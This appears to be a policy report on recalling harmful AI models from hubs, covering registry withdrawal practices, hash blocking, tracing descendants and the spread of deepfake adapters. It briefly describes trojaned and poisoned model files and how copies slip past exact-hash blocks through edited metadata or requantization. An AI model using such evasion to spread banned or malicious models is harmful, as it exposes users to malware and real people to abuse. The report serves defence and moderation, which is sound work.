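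A hub should be liable for weights it stores only if a specific report or its own test results have alerted it to a problem. It should be liable even without such notice when a model's own page advertises an illegal purpose, such as undressing real people, because the hub can find those models with a keyword search and removing them would affect honest users very little.

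## Withdrawing a model that has already been copied

A hub can disable a model's page within minutes, but this does not affect copies that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere. The problem is milder for package registries, because the programs that install packages repeatedly contact the registry.

### How package registries withdraw software

PyPI's administrators used to respond to malware mainly by deleting the whole project. Deletion was disruptive and almost impossible to reverse, so they had to be sure before acting, and people could install the package in the meantime. Since August 2024 they have been able to quarantine a project instead. Quarantine removes the project from the index that installers read and prevents its owner from changing it (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). An administrator can later restore or delete it.

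By the end of that year, PyPI had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. Its owner had broken PyPI's rules by disguising the code, and fixed this after administrators contacted them. Since so few quarantines were mistaken, PyPI could probably accept weaker evidence for them. It has considered quarantining a project automatically when two trusted researchers report it, or one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. That would help most at night and on weekends, when nobody may be available to check a report.

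Yanking is a milder option, mainly for broken releases. An installer skips a yanked release unless the user has asked for that exact version. The Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* says that a person who tries to install the release today should find it gone, but a computer still following last year's instructions should be able to install it, with a warning to the user. Mirrors, which are copies of the registry on other servers, may keep a yanked file only if they also copy the mark showing that it was yanked.

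Since August 2025, installers and mirrors have also been able to read a project's quarantine status, according to PyPI (2025). An installer can then report why the installation failed, rather than only that it can't find the package.

When npm confirms that a package is malicious, it removes the package, publishes a harmless placeholder under the same name and issues a public advisory. The placeholder stops anyone else from taking the name. In January 2018, npm deleted some packages as spam without leaving placeholders, and other users published new code under eleven of the names. None of it was harmful, but an attacker could have used those names to send malware to every project that depended on the originals.

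#### The left-pad incident

In March 2016 the developer Azer Koçulu removed 273 packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. One of the others was left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects used it, often through other packages, and hundreds of installations a minute began to fail.

Another developer published an identical package within ten minutes. But the replacement was version 1.0.0, and many projects required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored the original from a backup, which ended the disruption after two and a half hours.

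npm then made packages harder to remove. Once a version was more than 24 hours old, its maintainer had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other people's installations. Within days, some users had published packages that listed everything in the registry as a dependency, so that every package had at least one other package depending on it. npm removed those too, according to npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016).

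npm has since loosened the rule to let maintainers handle more removals themselves, because these were its most common support request (npm, 2020). Maintainers can remove a package in its first 72 hours if no other package depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have a single owner. Maintainers whose packages don't qualify can deprecate them, which leaves them available but shows a warning at every installation. npm calls this "a good compromise between reliability and author control".

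A model hub can't simply copy this rule. Derivatives don't need their parent, so the number of them is a poor guide to what a removal would break. Removal would break programs that fetch the model by name, and the hub would have to look for those in its download traffic. The hub also shouldn't let high download counts prevent the removal of a dangerous model. npm's limits apply to maintainers who change their minds, but its staff can still remove malware of any age.

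### Why a downloaded model is harder to reach

Registries can withdraw software because computers install it again and again. A company may rebuild an application several times a day, and each build can fetch its packages from the registry. Developers can also run `npm audit`, which sends the names and versions of a project's packages to the registry. The registry returns any warnings, and npm then identifies which other packages are affected because they depend on a vulnerable one. A developer who installed a package months ago can therefore learn about a problem discovered yesterday.

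Someone who has downloaded a GGUF file can run it for years without an internet connection. But programs that load a model by its Hugging Face name usually check for a newer version first, and Hugging Face could use that check to deliver a warning. The warning would not reach people who copy the file to another machine or open it directly in a program such as llama.cpp.

The effect of a recall also depends on whether users want it to succeed. Someone who downloaded one of Mir2k's models, which contained a hidden Windows trojan, would want to know, so recalling malware can protect people who already have the file. Someone who downloaded an adapter for making nude pictures of an actress already knows what it does and would probably ignore a notice. When people want a model because it is harmful, a recall can do little except make it harder for others to get.

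### The steps of a model recall

A recall that borrows from the registries would have five steps:

1. **Freeze the files.** The hub blocks downloads and changes, but keeps a private copy as evidence.
2. **Block the hashes.** It rejects any upload whose hash matches a withdrawn file, and searches its existing repositories for matches.
3. **Trace the descendants.** It looks for models that people made from the withdrawn one and decides which of them have the same fault.
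4. **Notify downloaders.** It tells people what was wrong and what to do with their copies.
5. **Alert other hubs.** It sends them the hashes, the reason for the withdrawal and the evidence.

A hub should first freeze a suspect repository, before it is certain that the files are malicious. Hugging Face has not always done this. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a repository whose pickle files ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted an outside server when opened. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but it was still publicly accessible at the time of the report. PyPI could have hidden a package in that state while someone checked it. A temporary freeze would also harm an honest publisher less than a deletion, if the hub reviewed it quickly.

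#### Why exact hashes stop matching

A hash identifies an exact file, so copies of the same model can have different hashes. Suppose that three of a model's weights are 0.12, −0.31 and 0.47. An 8-bit copy might store them as 12, −31 and 47, to be multiplied by 0.01. A 4-bit copy might store 1, −3 and 5, to be multiplied by 0.1, which gives 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5. The two copies would behave similarly, but their files contain different numbers and so have unrelated hashes. Changing one word of the description inside a GGUF file also changes its hash, so someone can evade a block without quantizing the model again.

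A hub could hash the weights separately from the rest of the file. This would catch copies with an edited description, but the hub would need a weight fingerprint to catch copies at a different precision. Matching weights can also flag harmless files. The weights in Mir2k's files worked normally, and other people may have published the same weights without the malware. The hub should block the poisoned files in that attack, and search for matching weights when a model has been trained to write insecure code.

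Quantizing a poisoned file again can also remove part of an attack. Düzgün notes that programs ignore the part of the file that held the trojan. A new copy of a Mir2k model would therefore normally lose the trojan but could keep the poisoned chat template. The hub would have to examine the copy to know which warning applied.

#### How much tracing would find

Suppose a withdrawn model has four children, each with five quantized copies, for a total of 24 descendants. If uploaders recorded 40% of the parent-child links, and each link is equally likely to be missing, the hub can expect to find 1.6 of the four children. It can find a copy only if both links above it are recorded, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so it can expect to find 3.2 of the 20 copies. In total, the hub can expect to find about five of the 24 descendants.

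The general formula for this family is 4p + 20p², where p is the share of links on record.

| Links recorded | Children found | Copies found | Total out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 18.1 | 21.9 |

These figures are averages. If 40% of links are recorded, there is a 13% chance that none of the four children has its parent listed, and the search then finds nothing. Gaps in real records are also less random than that calculation assumes, since one careless uploader may leave the parent blank on dozens of models.

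The hub can improve the result most by first finding the withdrawn model's four children. If it identified all four by comparing weights, it could follow existing records to 40% of their copies, and the total found would rise from about five to 12. Checking the remaining copies' weights would find more but would also produce some false matches.

Some descendants of a withdrawn model can stay up. If the fault was a poisoned template, a fine-tune with a clean template is harmless. If the fault was a hidden behaviour in the weights, further training may or may not have removed it, so someone has to test each fine-tune. Merges are the hardest to judge. When someone merges an adapter for a real person's face into a full image model, the merged model may still produce that face, even though no separate adapter file remains.

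#### Warning users without tracking them

A hub can e-mail people who were logged in when they downloaded a model, but Hugging Face doesn't require an account for most public models. A better method would be for programs such as LM Studio to check the hashes of a user's files against a public list of hashes of malicious files.

Checking for withdrawn models need not reveal which models a person has. `npm audit` sends package names to the registry. Older versions of npm left out names that might be private, but the audit then missed vulnerabilities, so later versions include those names. A program that checks models could avoid this trade-off by downloading the whole list and comparing hashes on the user's own machine.

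The notice has to include instructions, because the obvious reaction can be wrong. Cornelißen advises people with a Mir2k file to stop using it, but not to delete it until they know whether anyone needs it as evidence, and ending the trojan's process can crash Windows. Mir2k's earlier uploads have different hashes from the final versions, so the list of hashes must cover every version the hub ever served.

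Public lists are less suitable for abusive models. A public list of hashes of banned deepfake adapters would help other hubs find the adapters, but it could also help users find them. Hubs could exchange the hashes privately instead. Each hub should still check a report before acting on it, because otherwise one hub's mistake could remove a legitimate model everywhere.

### Three withdrawals and what survived them

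#### A malicious model on Ollama

By the time Hugging Face disabled the five malicious models that Malspark found in November 2026, their downloads had risen from the reported 2,428 to 2,807, according to Faisal. Some of the extra 379 may have come from researchers who had read the report.

One of the files was still available from Ollama on 29 November, under the name qwen3-1.7b-cyber. Its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen checked the file's listing without downloading the model and found that its hash matched one Malspark had published two days earlier.

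This should have been the easiest kind of copy to find, because nobody had quantized it again or edited it, and the account name was the same on both platforms. Ollama would only have needed to compare Malspark's short list with the hashes it already stored. Ollama also makes the program that runs the model, so it could remove the download and warn people who had the file.

#### Civitai's models of real people

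When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, it gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users were already organising on the chat service Discord to save them, and this effort grew quickly after the announcement. They shared a program, hosted on Hugging Face, that could copy Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

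The copies had generic names, so the archivists built a separate website where visitors can look up a model by its old name, old address or hash. The site shows sample pictures and links to the copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media used it to trace models from a list of deleted ones that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had compiled. Hugging Face could have run the same search on its own files much faster, since the list included the hashes.

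*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) measured this kind of archiving on a larger scale. It used a language model to read the descriptions of image models on eight hubs and found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately, that advertised a use at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Most are for sexual images, and over a third reproduce characters or other material that may belong to someone else. Many are therefore legal or permitted on the hub where they appear.

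Wang and colleagues also studied CivArchive, a site that lists models from other hubs and publishes no content policy. Of the 8,318 such models listed there, 997 had disappeared from Civitai, where they came from, but people could still get them through CivArchive. The site often relies on files that its users store on Hugging Face. The researchers traced 3,820 of those files to 942 repositories and only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no model card or an empty one. Two repositories held the same 9,982 files, close to Hugging Face's limit of 10,000 files in a folder.

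Archives therefore let people get around one hub's ban, but another hub can easily target them. Hugging Face could review 424 accounts in a few days. It would have to review them carefully, because an archive of 10,000 adapters may be mostly harmless. The people who run these accounts could also open new ones.

#### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models, from its Hugging Face account without public explanation. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's account stopped working until someone changed the download address. Other accounts were soon hosting the same weights, which the model's licence allowed.

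People also kept building on it. Users of LibLib, a Chinese hub, uploaded 261 new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in about a month in the summer of 2025, according to *Customization under Fire* (2026). Anyone who used one also needed access to a copy of the base model. Runway's removal broke some software for a while, but there is no sign that it ended the model's use. A developer that tries to withdraw a popular model two years after release is very unlikely to succeed.

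### Is removal futile?

People who consider removal futile can point to copies on rival hubs and in archives, and to creators who avoid hubs altogether. On the anonymous forum 4chan, a user who asked where to find more adapters learned that one respected maker shared them only by torrent, which sends files directly between users' computers.

Lost models are also easy to replace. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, note that as few as 20 pictures can be enough to train an adapter. People don't always need a specialised model, either. Wang and colleagues gave harmful requests to a sample of the models they had found and to those models' base models. Another AI model rated the harmfulness of the resulting pictures from 1 to 5. The base models' pictures averaged 3.07, and the specialised models' pictures averaged 3.42 when the request matched the model's purpose. The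 difference is modest, but specialised models should matter more for images of a particular person, since a base model can't draw a private individual who wasn't in its training data.

That some people can still get a model doesn't mean everyone who would have used it will. At the time of 404 Media's report, the 5,000 known copies on Hugging Face were at most a tenth of the 50,000 or more models that Civitai had deleted. More copies certainly exist elsewhere, at least on private disks. But someone who searches Hugging Face for an actress's name won't find the copies called "Test model", because finding those requires knowing that the archive site exists.

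Downloads are also concentrated. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5% of providers of safeguard-removed models had over 60% of downloads. If a hub withdrew everything from those providers and half of their users found a substitute, total downloads of such models would still fall by 30%. This assumes that the providers don't return under new names, which a hub would have to watch for.

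The most important unknown is how many people look beyond the first search results. Copies on smaller hubs seem to attract far fewer users than the originals. The models that Wang and colleagues found on SeaArt, 93% of which came from Civitai, averaged 172 downloads, compared with 1,549 for those on Civitai. This comparison is rough, because the two groups aren't the same models and SeaArt's visitors can run many models in the browser without downloading them.

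The forum posts also show that even small obstacles matter. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts from a 4chan thread where people made sexual images of real women. They counted 26,523 requests for images, models or instructions, and only 3.7% received a reply that supplied something. Some people may have got what they wanted privately, and the team's software will have missed some replies. But people would have little reason to ask strangers for these images if anyone could easily make them.

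Help from experienced users can remove that obstacle. Of 71 named users who started posting their own images during the study, 40 had first interacted with someone who gave out guides or advice. Named users wrote less than 5% of the posts, so they may not be typical. Still, the finding suggests that a ban on models would work better if websites also removed guides to using them.

#### What before-and-after studies measured

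Three studies either compare activity before and after a shutdown or rule change, or track it only afterwards. None measures how often people used a particular model before and after its removal.

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and a huge number of its models appeared on CivArchive the next day. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration, but CivArchive copies its listings from other sites, so its operators may have imported the models in bulk without thousands of creators deciding to move. On Civitai, the number of new models with prohibited or restricted uses barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts are a poor test of the ban on depicting real people, because it came late in May and affected only a small share of the models in the study. The team collected data until May 2026, so models that Civitai had deleted by then may be missing from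 both counts.

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models and other tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that users may have moved there after Civitai's ban. Their data begins on 9 June, after the ban, so it doesn't show how common such mentions were before. A rise two months later could also have another cause, such as the release of a popular new model.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) has the most careful design. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off. The study followed three other sites for 48 weeks, starting in November 2024. For each site, it combined activity in other pornographic categories to closely match deepfake activity before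 these events, then used that combination to estimate what deepfake activity would have been without them.

On all three sites, posts or requests for deepfakes rose above the estimate and stayed there for a long time. The increase on one site began before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved to other sites instead of declining.

The increase is good evidence that the law and the closure did not discourage people on the remaining sites. It is weaker evidence that total activity stayed the same. If MrDeepfakes had lost 100 posts a week and the three sites in the study had gained a combined 60, the study would have found an increase while the total fell by 40. AI image tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which could have increased deepfake posts without affecting the other categories. The study counts images and requests, so it can't show what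 happens when a hub withdraws the models that make the images.

A hub could directly test whether Civitai's ban reduced downloads of the models it deleted. Civitai identified every model by its hash, and researchers have the list of deleted models. The hub could add up downloads of the copies it can find and compare them with the same models' downloads on Civitai in the months before the ban. This count would miss copies shared privately or by torrent. Because interest in older models tends to fade anyway, the comparison should also include similar models that Civitai kept. Even so, the result would be much better evidence than either side of the argument now has.

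Until then, removal will probably reduce casual use but do little to stop committed users. Removing copies quickly probably matters more than removing every one, because interest in most models fades within weeks.

### Controls outside the hub

#### Software that runs models

The makers of programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama can reach users a hub can't. Their programs could refuse to load GGUF files with extra data at the end and check each file against a list of known malware. An update would protect people who had downloaded a file before anyone knew it was dangerous.

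People who want a harmful model could get around this by keeping the old version of the program or, if its code is open, deleting the check. Optional controls achieve little. For example, Wang and colleagues found a safety filter for image models in only 45 of the 1,141 full-sized models in their collection, and eight of those 45 came with instructions for turning it off. A list of blocked models would also give a few software makers power over what people run on their own computers, which is easier to justify for trojans than for legal but offensive models.

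#### Companies that run models for others

An inference host can withdraw a model completely, because it runs the model on its own machines and sends customers the results, never the weights. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models in their collection on two such services, 3,928 of them on Runware. More than a third of these models came from CivArchive, which suggests that a host can end up offering models that another platform has banned.

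These companies don't say how often customers use each model, so the number of listings may exaggerate the harm. They are still a good place to act, because many people don't own a computer that can run a large model, and the companies could check the hashes of new models against other hubs' removal lists before offering them.

#### Payment companies

Payment companies can act against an entire site, as they did with Civitai. But they have no particular skill in judging models, and a site that depends on them may remove lawful material to keep its account.

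Sites can also find other ways to collect money. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew, and report that financial pressure has had only limited effects on harmful content elsewhere. Such pressure might work better against individual sellers. Wang and colleagues linked 668 models, mostly through two shared documents, to a business that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions. Closing the business's payment accounts would affect it on every hub where it advertised, without affecting other people's models.

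#### Developers' release decisions

Before publishing the weights, developers of base models can keep sexual images out of the training data, test how easily someone could remove the safeguards, or first offer access through their own service. Since they can't take the weights back, a few months of restricted access may be their only chance to fix a serious problem.

Relatively few developers would have to change their practices to make a difference. Three families of base models (Illustrious, Pony and the early versions of Stable Diffusion) account for 79% of the models with a known base in Wang and colleagues' collection. Illustrious and Pony are derivatives of a later Stable Diffusion model, so the decisions of developers who modify existing models matter too.

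Careful releases can't replace moderation by hubs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating models, while the platforms that distribute them are mainly responsible for how easily people can get them. A developer can publish a model trained without any sexual images, and a stranger can later publish an adapter that lets it generate them. The developer can't withdraw that adapter, so the hub hosting it has to decide whether to remove it.
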